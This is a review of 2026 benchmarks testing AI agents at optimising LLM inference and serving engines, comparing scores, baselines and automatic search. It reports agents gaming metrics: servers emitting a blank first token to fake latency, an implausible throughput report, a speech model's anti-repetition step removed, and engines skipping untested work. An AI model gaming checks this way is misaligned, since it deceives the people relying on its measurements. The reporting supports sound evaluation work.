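Tasks that ask for a working function score 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Tasks that ask for speed use a stricter formula. If *s* is the agent's speedup over the starting code and *r* is the expert's, then

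score = 0 if *s* ≤ *r*, and otherwise the smaller of 1 and ln(*s* ÷ *r*) ÷ ln(*r*).

Suppose the expert made the code 1.5 times as fast and the agent made it 1.8 times as fast. The agent's version is then 1.2 times as fast as the expert's, so the agent scores ln(1.2) ÷ ln(1.5) = 0.182 ÷ 0.405, or about 0.45. An agent that only matches the expert scores zero, and full marks require the square of the expert's speedup, which is 2.25 here.

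| Expert's speedup | Agent's speedup | Agent's lead over the expert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | none | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 20% | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 50% | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.32 | 20% | 1 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 20% | 0.13 |

An agent that beats the expert by 20% can therefore earn full marks or almost nothing, depending on how much the expert sped up the code. If the expert made the code four times as fast, the agent would have to make it 16 times as fast to earn full marks, which the hardware may not allow.

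Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score, 36.53%. This figure averages pass-or-fail results with partial credit for beating an expert, so it isn't the share of tasks solved. An agent that exactly equalled the expert on every speed task would score zero on those tasks, while ISO-Bench would count each one as a success if the agent had worked on the right bottleneck. The table gives Ding and colleagues' scores in percent, and its last column covers only the inference and serving tasks, from all three formats.

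| Model | Kernel | Repository | End-to-end | Overall | Inference and serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.2 | 21.6 | 62.9 | 36.5 | 26.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 26.1 | 19.6 | 56.4 | 28.1 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 28.8 | 16.6 | 44.1 | 27.7 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.5 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 24.5 | 21.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4 | 13.7 | 25.1 | 21.9 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.1 | 13.5 | 22.7 | 17.6 | 7.2 |
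| Qwen3.7-Max | 16.5 | 12.8 | 20.4 | 16.1 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.1 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 13.3 | 3.9 |

Every model scored lower on the repository tasks than on the kernel tasks, which Ding and colleagues take as a sign that long work across many files is harder. But seven of the eight models did best on the end-to-end tasks, which also allow changes throughout the repository, so the size of the codebase can't be the whole explanation. Scoring may also contribute, because the agent could submit only one solution to a kernel task but up to 16 to an end-to-end task, with the best one counting. The proportion of pass-or-fail tasks may differ between formats too. It is therefore safer to compare models within one format than to compare scores across formats.

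Ding and colleagues also read through three models' work on one end-to-end training task. Claude Opus 5 tried its ideas in short local runs before submitting them. When one change seemed to slow the program down, it found that the edit had forced the compiler to rebuild stored code. It repeated the comparison under equal conditions, found no slowdown, and kept the change. The two weaker models more often blamed or credited their latest edit without checking for other causes, and they used official submissions to find bugs. One task is little evidence, but an agent tuning a serving engine could also blame an edit for a temporary slowdown, since a restarted engine is slow until it warms up.

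### SWE-Serve: features that must work in a live server

Much of the work on a serving engine is adding features, such as support for a new model or a new form of speculative decoding. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) contains 53 such tasks, built from 83 pull requests that SGLang's maintainers had merged since December 2025. The expert's solution typically changes about 550 lines in seven files. To complete a task, the agent must pass every hidden test, covering both the new feature and existing functions that it might have broken. Only three tasks also include a speed requirement.

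Williams and colleagues ran 11 models three times on every task, using the same simple agent program. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 75%, and cost an average of $17.40 and $12.26 per task respectively. Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna each scored 64%, and Luna cost only $0.95 per task. The other models were DeepSeek V4 Flash (55%), GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash (48% each), Laguna S 2.1 (46%) and Inkling S (35%). Across all models, agents passed 75% of attempts at tasks on kernels, quantisation and performance, but only 43% of attempts at adding support for new models and backends.

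For 19 tasks, the hidden tests include starting a real server with the real model and sending it requests. Agents succeeded in 45.9% of their attempts at these tasks. When Williams and colleagues excluded the live-server tests from scoring, the same patches passed 69.4% of the time. So a third of the patches that passed every other test failed in a running server. On a task to support Gemma 4, a mixture-of-experts model, 16 of 33 patches failed in this way.

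Removing any tests would produce some of that difference, because fewer tests are easier to pass. Williams and colleagues checked this on 12 tasks by removing equal numbers of live-server tests and other tests. Removing the live-server tests turned 16 failures into passes on average, compared with 8 for the other tests. Live-server tests seem to catch more failures, but across these 396 patches the difference in pass rate was only 2.1 percentage points, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. The result still matters to operators, because they can't use a patch that fails in a live server.

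Agents' pass rate was also 29 percentage points lower on GPU tasks that tested overlapping operations than on those that didn't, although only six tasks tested this. It was 21 points lower where the tests required the server to keep correct information from one operation to the next, as a KV cache must.

### Newer models and longer runs

None of these three benchmarks has results for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and the models tested on ISO-Bench are older than those tested on the other two. Two benchmarks from November 2026 fill part of the gap.

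*SWE-GPU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design for 417 tasks from 30 GPU projects, including FlashInfer and Triton. GPT-6 Astra solved 58.3% of the general tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 58.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 56.7%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 55.3%, so the best open-weight models no longer fail completely, as those in ISO-Bench did. Older agents often wrote code that didn't compile. The newest ones rarely do, and most of their failures now come from failing the tests.

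Of the 417 tasks, 39 also measure speed, but Chen and colleagues report results on these for only four older agents, each of which passed the correctness tests on at most three tasks. In one of these tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex rewrote a FlashInfer function that adds new entries to the KV cache. The expert's version cut the delay by 11.4%, while the agent's cut it by 2.1%. Both used the same basic approach, but the agent's code recalculated some index data on every call and made the CPU wait for the GPU.

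Time limits also hold scores down. In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out that most Φ-Bench tasks allow only 1.5 hours. They gave six newer models 12 or 24 hours on each of 25 training and inference tasks, and 135 of the 150 runs improved their best result in the second half of the time. The typical late gain was about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. GPT-6 Astra led after a quarter of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 led from the halfway point.

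Given a full day, an agent can do much better than the expert. Claude Opus 5.5 compressed the KV cache of video-generating models by a factor of 19.9, compared with 6.8 for the human-designed method, and the videos looked better. The same model scored 0.510 on the serving task of *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which compares agents with human-built systems. Dynamo, NVIDIA's serving framework, scored 0.460.

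### Solutions the agent may already know

Because the original changes are public, an agent may be able to look up the answer. Williams and colleagues measured this in a trial with open internet access. At least one of three GPT-5.6 models retrieved the original pull request or a file from the finished solution on 32% of the tasks at the second-highest reasoning setting, and on 4% at the medium setting. For the real evaluation, they blocked every public site except Hugging Face, which the agents needed for downloading models, and checked the record of every run for attempts to get around the block.

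Ding and colleagues also restricted internet access and removed the project's history from the agent's copy of the code. They scored any attempt as zero if their monitors detected cheating. Nangia and colleagues allowed internet access for downloads and logged it.

Blocking the internet doesn't help if the model saw the solution in training. Nangia and colleagues think leading models had probably seen the changes in ISO-Bench. SWE-Serve's tasks are more recent, and each contains a marker string that developers can use to keep the benchmark out of future training data. But Williams and colleagues can't rule out that models had already seen SGLang's public code, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. None of these teams measured how much this exposure raises scores, so an agent may do worse on a problem with no public solution.

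### Problems that somebody else has chosen

Matching a known change is evidence that an agent can implement one, but much of an engineer's work is deciding what to change. ISO-Bench specifies the bottleneck to fix, and SWE-Serve specifies the feature to build. Only Φ-Bench's ten end-to-end tasks leave that choice to the agent, and even those are problems the builders selected because a better solution exists. For every speed task, they required the reference solution to be at least 1.1 times as fast as the starting code.

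The engineer of a live service doesn't know in advance that an improvement exists. Merged pull requests mostly record ideas that worked and leave out the days spent on ideas that didn't. The benchmark tasks also favour small changes, since ISO-Bench excludes pull requests that touch ten or more files, such as a redesign of the scheduler. All three main benchmarks use at most one GPU per task, so they don't test how an agent would split a model across several. Open-ended server tasks test an agent's engineering judgment more directly, because the agent receives a model and a workload and must find the improvements itself.

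## Benchmarks in which agents must deliver a whole fast server

In the most open-ended benchmarks, an agent receives a model, one or more GPUs and a workload, and must produce a running server. Nobody tells it where the bottleneck is. It may tune an existing engine, change the engine's code or write a new one.

Three studies from 2026 tested whether agents could deliver a whole fast server, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, an automatic search over ordinary engine settings, without a language model, beat every agent. In the other two, agents often beat production engines, in one case by a factor of almost five. The agents improved between the studies, but much of the conflict comes from the researchers' use of different baselines.

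### InferenceBench: two hours and an empty workspace

*InferenceBench* (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives an agent one H100 and two hours to serve Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, as fast as possible. The agent gets no starter code, but it has internet access and full control of the machine. Each run has one of four goals: a short wait for the first token after a long prompt, fast decoding of a long answer, high throughput with up to 64 requests at once, or a balance of all three.

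The finished server must pass a quality gate by keeping at least 95% of the original model's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. A judging agent then inspects the run for cheating. If the server fails either check or doesn't work, the run scores 1, the same as the baseline, a plain PyTorch server. In April 2026, Yeon and colleagues tested 15 combinations of model and agent program, running each combination three times per goal, for 180 runs in all. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the newest models tested.

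The table gives speedups over the PyTorch server. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four.

| Goal | Best agent overall (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | vLLM with default settings | Automatic search of vLLM settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 3.47 | 1.25 | 4.37 |
| Time per output token | 12.03 | 2.25 | 15.23 |
| Throughput | 33.93 | 48.69 | 46.70 |
| Balance of all three | 3.01 | 1.96 | 5.69 |
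| Overall | 8.08 | 4.05 | 11.53 |

The PyTorch server took 41 milliseconds per token, more than nine times the minimum the hardware allows at 16-bit precision, so vLLM is a better baseline. Seven of the 15 agents beat vLLM's default settings overall, and the best was about twice as fast. On the throughput goal, however, every agent averaged below the default settings of both vLLM and SGLang.

### A search without a language model

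The automatic search tries combinations of the options that an engine's developers have documented. For vLLM, these include how many requests and tokens to process per step, how much GPU memory to use, whether to reuse shared prefixes, how to quantise the weights and the KV cache, which attention kernel to run, and how many tokens to draft. The search program starts the server with each combination and measures its performance. After two hours, it keeps the best configuration that passes the checks.

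Yeon and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the next combination of settings. Random search picks values without using earlier results. SMAC fits a statistical model to the results so far and tries a combination that the model predicts could do better. TPE favours values that are more common in the good configurations tested so far than in the bad ones. SMAC scored 11.53, TPE 11.25 and random search 10.20, so even random search beat the best agent overall. Testing many configurations mattered, but the method of choosing them made little difference.

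People had chosen vLLM for the search and listed the options worth varying, while the agents had to work out both themselves. On throughput, the search did no better than vLLM's defaults, since the difference between 46.70 and 48.69 is within the measurement error. The big gain in throughput came from changing the engine to Hugging Face's TGI, where searches over the settings reached between 77 and 89, although the defaults scored only 42. Each search had its own two hours, so comparing all three engines would take an operator six hours.

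The search is also cheap. Two hours on an H100 cost about $4 at the rental price of $1.99 an hour that Yeon and colleagues assume. A run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the same GPU time plus about $17 of model usage.

### How the agents spent their two hours

The agents mostly found one configuration that worked and stayed with it. In 169 of the 180 runs (93.9%), the final server ran on vLLM. The median run launched vLLM with just one set of non-default options in two hours. The agent tried no non-default options in 31% of runs, and three or more sets in only 2%. When agents restarted a server, they reused the same options 81% of the time, usually to recover from a crash.

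The agents mentioned quantisation in 96% of the runs and speculative decoding in 84%, but they rarely tested these ideas. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a working server after 28 minutes of one decoding run. It tried two small changes, ran out of GPU memory on a restart, and then spent about 90 minutes checking that the server was still up and restating its plan.

Some agents also found good servers but failed to deliver them. In a run with the balanced goal, Claude Opus 4.6 changed two settings at once without measuring in between, and the final restart crashed, so it delivered no server. To measure the effect of such losses, Yeon and colleagues rescored each run by the best valid server the agent had measured at any point. Opus 4.6's score rose from 3.89 to 7.77 and GPT-5.5's from 4.22 to 6.81. Sonnet 4.6's rose only from 8.08 to 9.44, because it usually kept the good results it found.

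For the two latency goals, the best servers that agents measured were faster than anything the searches delivered, even across all three engines (7.84 against 5.06 for the first token, and 18.07 against 15.23 for decoding). Agents could therefore sometimes find excellent settings for latency, but they never did for throughput.

Two changes to the task helped a great deal. One added instructions to measure a baseline first, change one thing at a time, log each result, and keep the last 15 minutes for validation. The other started the agent from a working but untuned vLLM server. The overall scores in the last row of the table are the geometric means of the four published averages.

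| Condition | GPT-5.4: overall score | GPT-5.4: valid runs, of 12 | Claude Opus 4.7: overall score | Claude Opus 4.7: valid runs, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 5.08 | 10 | 2.25 | 5 |
| Instructions on how to experiment | 5.51 | 11 | 8.61 | 11 |
| Working vLLM server at the start | 6.2 | 12 | 7.8 | 11 |

With about four sentences of advice on method, Opus 4.7 rose from thirteenth place to a score above the best agent's, so its original score had understated what it could do. But neither change brought either agent's score up to that of the search, and the median agent that started from a working server still tried only two configurations.

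Naming the engine also helped. GPT-5.4 had never chosen TGI on its own, but it could tune TGI reasonably well. When the instructions required it to use TGI, its throughput score rose from 26 to 61, which is above the score for vLLM's defaults.

The judging agent flagged 11 runs for cheating. To meet the first-token goal, two agents independently made their servers send a blank token before they started processing the prompt. This cut the measured delay to under 3 milliseconds, and the real answer followed, so the servers could still pass the accuracy check. Another server reported 118 million tokens per second and narrowly passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers where 121.6 were required. To test the judge, people checked 50 runs by hand and found no false accusations and one missed violation.

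### ServerBench: how much useful work a dollar buys

ServerBench (Zhong et al., November 2026) is built around the trade-off between total throughput and speed per user. The agent designs the server and decides how many coding sessions the server should handle at once.

The score is the value of the tokens delivered on time, divided by the cost of the GPUs. Each request has a value, calculated from fixed prices for input and output tokens. Let *G* be the value of all completed requests per dollar of GPU cost, and let *f* be the share of that value that comes from requests that met the limits on both TTFT and TPOT. The score is then

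*D* = *G* × *f*.

Claude Opus 5.5's server for Qwen3.5 9B, for example, delivered $3.65 worth of tokens on time and used $0.83 worth of GPU time, so *D* = 3.65 ÷ 0.83 = 4.40. Its *G* was 5.56, so about 79% of the value arrived on time. Claude Sonnet 5.5's server did more work in total (*G* = 6.42), but only 68% of the value was on time, and its *D* was slightly lower, at 4.34. These figures aren't profits, since they leave out the cost of developing the server, and nobody paid the listed prices.

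The requests come from the recorded coding sessions in AgentX. Each session sends its next request only after the server has answered the earlier requests it depends on, so a slow server also completes less of the work. Zhong and colleagues replaced the private text with artificial text of the same length and kept the pattern of shared prefixes. They took the latency limits from an SGLang reference server before the agents started. For Qwen3.5 9B, the limits were 4.1 seconds to the first token and 23.5 milliseconds per token after that.

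Each agent had eight hours, no internet access and a minimal server that handled one request at a time. Agents were not allowed to lower the model's precision, so they couldn't use quantisation, which many agents used in InferenceBench. The researchers then rebuilt each server elsewhere, ran it for 30 minutes on sessions drawn with new random seeds, and checked its outputs and code.

The table shows the score *D* for the six models that delivered a valid server on all three tasks, with the number of simultaneous sessions in brackets. The L40 is an NVIDIA data-centre GPU that costs less than the H100.

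| Agent | Gemma E4B, one L40 | Qwen3.5 9B, two L40s | Qwen3.8 27B at 4 bits, two L40s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reference engine | 0.61 (8), vLLM | 1.62 (1), SGLang | 1.47 (1), vLLM |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.47 (40) | 4.40 (16) | 2.64 (8) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.97 (32) | 4.34 (20) | 2.01 (12) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.75 (32) | 3.18 (12) | 1.48 (4) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.59 (24) | 2.84 (4) | 0.98 (4) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.15 (24) | 1.16 (1) | 0.62 (6) |
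| GPT-6 Sol | 0.55 (5) | 1.11 (1) | 0.26 (2) |

Across all 11 models, 22 of the 33 runs produced a valid server, and 13 of those beat the best reference engine. Sonnet 5.5's server for Gemma had the largest gain, scoring 4.87 times as high as vLLM. The other 11 servers failed verification, for example by stalling on long prompts.

The reference engines might have scored higher with different loads or settings. Zhong and colleagues picked each engine's load by its total value *G*, before subtracting late requests, while the agents could pick the load that gave the best *D*. Zhong and colleagues also ran no automatic search over the engines' settings.

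### Choosing the load

Late requests add nothing to the score, so running more sessions helps only while the server can keep up. The best agents made the server faster first and then raised the load. Sonnet 5.5 kept its Gemma server at four sessions while it rewrote the engine, and raised the number as the engine improved. It tested 36 sessions, found that too many requests missed the TPOT limit, and submitted 32. When Zhong and colleagues ran the finished server with only two sessions, it scored 1.30 instead of 2.97.

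Opus 5.5 wrote a simulator of the workload to decide which loads to test on the Qwen3.5 server. With 20 sessions the total value was higher than with 16, but only 64% of it was on time, so the agent kept 16. On the same task, Claude Opus 5 reduced the load each time requests were late, from four sessions to two and then to one. This fixed the delays but left most of the GPUs' capacity unused, and the agent ended below the reference engine.

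Early measurement seems to have helped. The median time for the agent to get a server that could replay the workload was 0.90 hours in runs that reached at least twice the reference score, and 2.96 hours in valid runs that ended below the reference. A faster start leaves more time to improve the server, but it may just be a sign of a more capable agent.

### How real replies changed a decision

Agents in ServerBench also had to decide whether to use speculative decoding. The simplest form, called prompt lookup, needs no draft model. The server looks for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens in the text and drafts the tokens that followed it. This works when an answer repeats parts of the prompt, as edited code often does.

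Claude Opus 5 tested prompt lookup on random text, saw no benefit and left it out. Random text contains little to copy, so the test was very unlikely to show a benefit. Opus 5.5 got the same result at first. It then looked at 60 replies that the model had produced during a replay, fixed its test, measured more than two accepted tokens per step, and adopted the method.

Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by restarting Opus 5 twice from the same saved version of its Gemma server, with two more hours each time. In one of the two runs, they also gave the agent 205 replies from its own earlier replay and measurements of how well prompt lookup predicted them. Only the agent given this data adopted speculative decoding, and its server scored 1.13 and 1.31 times as high as the other on two new draws of the workload.

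This result comes from a single pair of runs, but the mechanism is plausible and the researchers measured it separately. With up to seven drafted tokens, the server produced 2.6 tokens per step on the replayed prompts and replies, and 1.2 on artificial text. The gain may be smaller for actual users because the replay forces every answer to a fixed length. A model that has to continue past the natural end of its answer may start to repeat itself, which makes copying more successful.

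A test on the right kind of workload can still mislead if the sample is lucky. In one run on Qwen3.8 27B, Opus 5.5 raised the load from 10 sessions to 16, and its score rose from 2.20 to 2.99. The same server scored 0.48 in the final test, because the on-time share fell from 76% to 17%. The agent had happened to test on a draw with unusually few requests ready at the start, lighter than about 96% of other draws. Scanning 128 other draws would have revealed this, and it takes less than eight seconds on a CPU. The 2.64 in the table comes from a different run of the same agent, because Zhong and colleagues report the strongest valid result for each pair.

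### RSIBench-Infra: official recipes on up to 32 accelerators

*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on much larger systems than ServerBench, which uses small models on one or two GPUs. Its 20 tasks, 16 in serving and 4 in training, cover language, video, speech and robot-control models. The largest model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and runs on 32 GPUs. Some tasks run on NVIDIA's H20 and others on Huawei's Ascend 910B2, an AI chip with its own software.

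The agent starts from a working system configured according to the model's official recipe. It has eight hours and may change any layer of the software, but not the model's weights. The researchers give the serving agents written instructions for the usual routine of measuring, diagnosing and retesting. The researchers then install the agent's changes on clean machines, check output quality and measure throughput. A submission that fails scores zero.

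Of 130 results, 86 (66%) were more than 1.10 times as fast as the recipe. Claude Opus 5.5 has results on only ten tasks because Anthropic's API blocked the other ten on safety-policy grounds.

| Agent | Tasks above 1.10 | Median speedup | Average hours used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 of 20 | 1.33 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 1.34 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 of 20 | 1.28 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14 of 20 | 1.21 | 6.9 |
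| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 20 | 1.28 | 6.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 of 20 | 1.13 | 5.2 |
| Seed Evolving | 10 of 20 | 1.09 | 5.7 |

Wu and colleagues went through every submission to see which changes were active in it. The most successful ones include both settings and new code:

| Change | Submissions that contain it | Of these, above 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger or better-used cache | 39 | 31 |
| Recorded GPU graphs or compilation | 35 | 31 |
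| Less work on the host processor | 27 | 18 |
| Scheduling of prefill and requests | 24 | 15 |
| Speculative decoding | 23 | 22 |
| Fused kernels | 20 | 15 |
| Different attention kernel from the engine's own selection | 17 | 16 |
| Different split of the model across devices | 17 | 15 |
| New or tuned matrix kernels | 15 | 15 |
| Communication between devices | 9 | 4 |
| Batch sizes within training steps | 7 | 1 |

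Most submissions contain several changes, so these counts can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Speculative decoding probably succeeded partly because of the workload. The language-serving tasks replay recorded agent sessions with at most four requests at a time, and the Kimi K3 task sends only one. With so few simultaneous requests, checking drafted tokens adds almost no time, but the gain would be smaller on a busy server.

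The researchers could not identify any change in seven of the 86 successes. Some results above 1.10 may therefore come from measurement variation or a difference between the recorded baseline and the system the agent received.

Of the 44 other results, 35 were valid but at or below 1.10, and nine scored zero. Four didn't start properly on the clean machines, four failed the quality check, and the reviewers rejected one for breaking the rules. In that case, Seed Evolving made a speech model faster by removing a step that discourages repetition. The speech was still intelligible enough to pass the automatic test.

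### How much room the recipes leave

Wu and colleagues used a simulator to estimate the hardware limit for every task. The official recipes reached between 2% and 70% of that limit. The lowest figures were for GLM-5.2 (2.0%) and GLM-5.3-Flash (2.8%), both on Ascend chips. The recipes reached 13% for Kimi K3, 15% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 30% for GLM-5.3, and 70% for LingBot-World, which generates interactive video.

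Some of this room for improvement is easy to use. For example, the recipe for GLM-5.2 had graph replay switched off during decode, and Kimi K3, as the agent, switched it on. In other cases the agents did deeper work and got much closer to the limit. Opus 5.5 made LLaDA2.1-mini, a model that writes text by diffusion, 6.11 times as fast, which brought it from 14% of the limit to 88%. Qwen3.8-Max used speculative decoding and a larger cache that spills into the host's memory to make the language model Inkling 3.33 times as fast, which brought it from 18% of the limit to 59%.

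The limits are estimates. For four tasks, including the two with the lowest percentages, the researchers extrapolated them from part of the workload. Even where the limit is 50 times faster than a recipe, it may not be possible to make the server 50 times faster. Still, the gap suggests that official recipes are a much easier standard on new or less common hardware.

### Agents that optimised their own model's server

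In three serving tasks in RSIBench-Infra, the model being served was also one of the agents. The paper doesn't give exact speedups for these pairs of agent and model, but its lists of changes and failures allow a partial comparison.

| Served model | The same model as agent | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Above 1.10 | GPT-6 Astra reached 1.80; Qwen3.8-Max's server failed to start |
| Kimi K3 | Valid result, size not given | None of those tested scored zero |
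| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Valid result, size not given | None of those tested scored zero |

GLM-5.3 sped up its own serving by tuning the matrix kernels in its mixture-of-experts layers. GPT-6 Astra wrote a new attention kernel for the same model, which brought the server from 30% to 54% of the hardware limit. GLM-5.3 did better than one outside agent, but nothing suggests that it had an advantage over the best one. On GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model from the same family, its server didn't start. There is little reason to expect an agent to have an advantage in serving its own model, because every agent has to use the same files and documentation to learn how the model is built.

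These tasks still contain no feedback loop, because the researchers start the improved server on separate machines after the agent has finished.

### Why the verdicts differ

| | InferenceBench | ServerBench | RSIBench-Infra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the agent | 2 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Starting point | Empty workspace | Minimal working server | Official recipe |
| Standard of comparison | PyTorch, default engines, automatic search | vLLM and SGLang | Official recipe |
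| Requests | Independent, up to 64 at once | Linked coding sessions | For language serving, recorded sessions with up to 4 requests at once |
| A failure counts as | 1 | No score | 0 |
| Failed runs | 63 of 180 (35%) | 11 of 33 (33%) | 9 of 130 (7%) |

The benchmarks give different impressions of agents mostly because they use different standards of comparison. In InferenceBench, the best agent improved on vLLM's defaults by a factor of 2.0, and the search improved on them by a factor of 2.8. The best agents in ServerBench improved on the better of two production engines by factors of 1.8 to 4.9, and the best agents in RSIBench-Infra improved on an official recipe by a median factor of about 1.3. The benchmarks use different workloads, so these results can't be ranked, but in all three the best agents improved on a standard engine. InferenceBench looks like a failure for agents mainly because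 it also includes a search that did better.

The way InferenceBench scores failures changes the ranking of the agents but doesn't explain why the search beat them. Sonnet 4.6 delivered a valid server in all 12 of its runs, so its result of 8.08 includes no penalty. Failure rates depend heavily on the starting point. When GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 began from a working vLLM server, their combined failures fell from 9 of 24 runs to 1, which is close to the low rate in RSIBench-Infra. In ServerBench, newer agents had to build most of the server themselves and still failed a third of the time, although they also faced stricter checks.

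Better models account for part of the difference. In ServerBench, where all agents had the same time and tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 2.1 to 4.3 times as high as Opus 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 2.6 to 3.8 times as high as GPT-6 Sol. Single runs are unreliable (Opus 5.5 scored both 2.64 and 0.48 on the same task), but the newer model scored higher in all six comparisons. The newer agents also ran many experiments and changed their plans in response, which the older agents in InferenceBench mostly didn't do.

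Simply giving agents more time seems to matter less. Yeon and colleagues gave three older Claude models up to eight hours, and the two stronger ones did slightly worse with eight hours than with two, partly because they had more chances to break a working server or to cheat. In RSIBench-Infra, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 stopped after less than half of their eight hours on average. Two hours would still have been too short for many runs in ServerBench, where the weaker agents needed about three hours just to get a usable measurement. Hu and colleagues gave newer models a full day and found that extra time helps an agent that keeps experimenting.

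The workload also affects how much an agent can gain. An engine's developers choose defaults that suit many kinds of traffic, but an agent in ServerBench can design its scheduler and cache for just one. InferenceBench's short, independent requests leave less room for such designs, and a program that only adjusts settings can achieve much of the possible gain.

Nobody has run an automatic search on the tasks in ServerBench or RSIBench-Infra, or tested the newest agents on InferenceBench. A search could probably have found some of the gains in RSIBench-Infra, such as when DeepSeek V4 Flash raised the number of drafted tokens from 4 to 8 on a Qwen model, or when Kimi K3 was split differently across its GPUs, but it couldn't have written GPT-6 Astra's attention kernel. An operator with a standard model can start with a search over two or three engines, which takes little compute. An agent's server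 should then have to beat the result of that search rather than the engine's defaults.

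## Experiments that let agents build or rewrite a serving engine

Zhong and colleagues gave the agents in ServerBench eight hours to produce a server. In three other projects from 2026, agents worked on the same engine over many sessions, in one case for 105 hours, and could replace any part of it. Each project produced engines that beat vLLM or SGLang on some workload, sometimes by a factor of two or three. But each engine serves only one model on one type of hardware. When the traffic changed, some became slower than a standard engine, and one stopped working.

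### SEIS: one small engine and 480 sessions

In *SEIS*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a working engine called mini-sglang and asked them to make it faster. Mini-sglang is a compact version of SGLang from LMSYS, the research organisation that hosts the SGLang project. It has about 5,000 lines of Python, compared with nearly 300,000 in SGLang, according to LMSYS's *Mini-SGLang* (2025). The two engines were almost equally fast when LMSYS ran Qwen3-32B on four GPUs without prefix caching. LMSYS built the smaller engine partly because new code in a large one can easily break unwritten assumptions and cause subtle bugs.

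In SEIS, short for "self-evolving inference systems", agents improved an engine that served Qwen3-0.6B, handling one request at a time on one H100. Half the runs used Claude Opus 5 as the agent and half used GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent itself doesn't change, and it doesn't run on the engine it is improving, so improvements to the engine don't help it make further ones.

A session lasts at most two hours. The agent gets a copy of the engine, nine test workloads, the correctness limits and a scoring program that it may not edit, but no suggestions about which techniques to use. Afterwards, a separate program runs the old and new engines on the same text. Their next-token probabilities must be close, and they must choose the same token about nine times in ten. The new engine must also be able to end an answer by itself. If it passes, the next session starts from its code even if it is slower than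 the old engine, because a large change may take several sessions to improve speed.

Xu and colleagues compared three ways of connecting sessions:

- independent sessions, which all start from the original engine, with only the best result counting;
- chains, in which each session continues from the code and written reports of the previous ones;
- chains with exchange, in which three chains run side by side and, after every three or every nine sessions, each agent may read the other chains' code and reports and adopt what it finds useful.

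In another set of chains, the agent had a smaller working memory and had to continue from a summary after about 128,000 tokens. Each setting had three chains of 20 sessions per agent, for a total of 24 chains and 480 sessions. To represent independent work, Xu and colleagues used the first sessions of 18 chains, nine per agent, because a first session inherits nothing. The table gives the final engines' speedups over mini-sglang on the nine test workloads.

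| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sessions, best of nine | 1.99 | 1.46 |
| Chains | 2.88 to 4.94 | 1.84 to 2.43 |
| Chains with smaller memory | 2.93 to 3.01 | 1.94 to 2.39 |
| Chains with exchange every three sessions | 3.26 to 3.39 | 2.89 to 2.96 |
| Chains with exchange every nine sessions | 5.50 to 6.28 | 2.14 to 2.22 |

All 24 chains ended with a faster engine than the best independent session produced. Each chain had 20 sessions to do so, but from the second session on, the median chain's engine was also faster than the expected best from the same number of independent sessions.

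An agent can make the first few improvements in two hours, but if it starts again from the original engine, it has to repeat them before it can go further. The chain that produced the best engine reached 1.73 times the original speed after one session and 3.19 times after 17. Early sessions moved the model's matrix products to 8-bit arithmetic and fused kernels, and later ones removed CPU delays that had mattered less while the GPU was slow.

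The evidence on how often chains should exchange work is weaker. Opus did best when its chains exchanged work every nine sessions, and GPT did best with exchanges every three. Xu and colleagues ran each setting only once per agent, and chains that share code aren't independent tests, so the best interval remains unknown. The gap between the two agents is also hard to interpret. The median session lasted 113 minutes for Opus and 63 for GPT, and some GPT engines were faster partly because they skipped work that the tests didn't check.

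### Where the speed came from

On 100 maths questions with answers of natural length, the best engine produced 1,942 tokens per second, 3.27 times mini-sglang's 594. The mean time per request fell from 295 to 89 milliseconds. Accuracy barely changed, going from 57.4% to 58.5% on a larger set of maths questions and from 88.1% to 87.8% on finding a fact in a long text.

The same engine scored 6.28 on the nine workloads the agents could see and 8.54 on 18 others they couldn't. Those higher figures are less realistic because these workloads force every answer to a fixed length. As in ServerBench, this can favour prompt lookup, the form of speculative decoding that the agents built. With speculation switched off, the engine was still 3.08 times as fast as the original on the natural answers. Speculation increased its speed by 6% on those answers, and by 24% when answers had to be 256 tokens long.

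Most of the real gain therefore came from making each ordinary decoding step cheaper. The agents changed 30 files:

| Per output token | mini-sglang | Best engine |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel calls | 403 | 134 |
| Of these, separate calls for normalisation and other simple arithmetic | 169 | fewer than 1 |
| Total kernel time | 1.49 ms | 0.77 ms |

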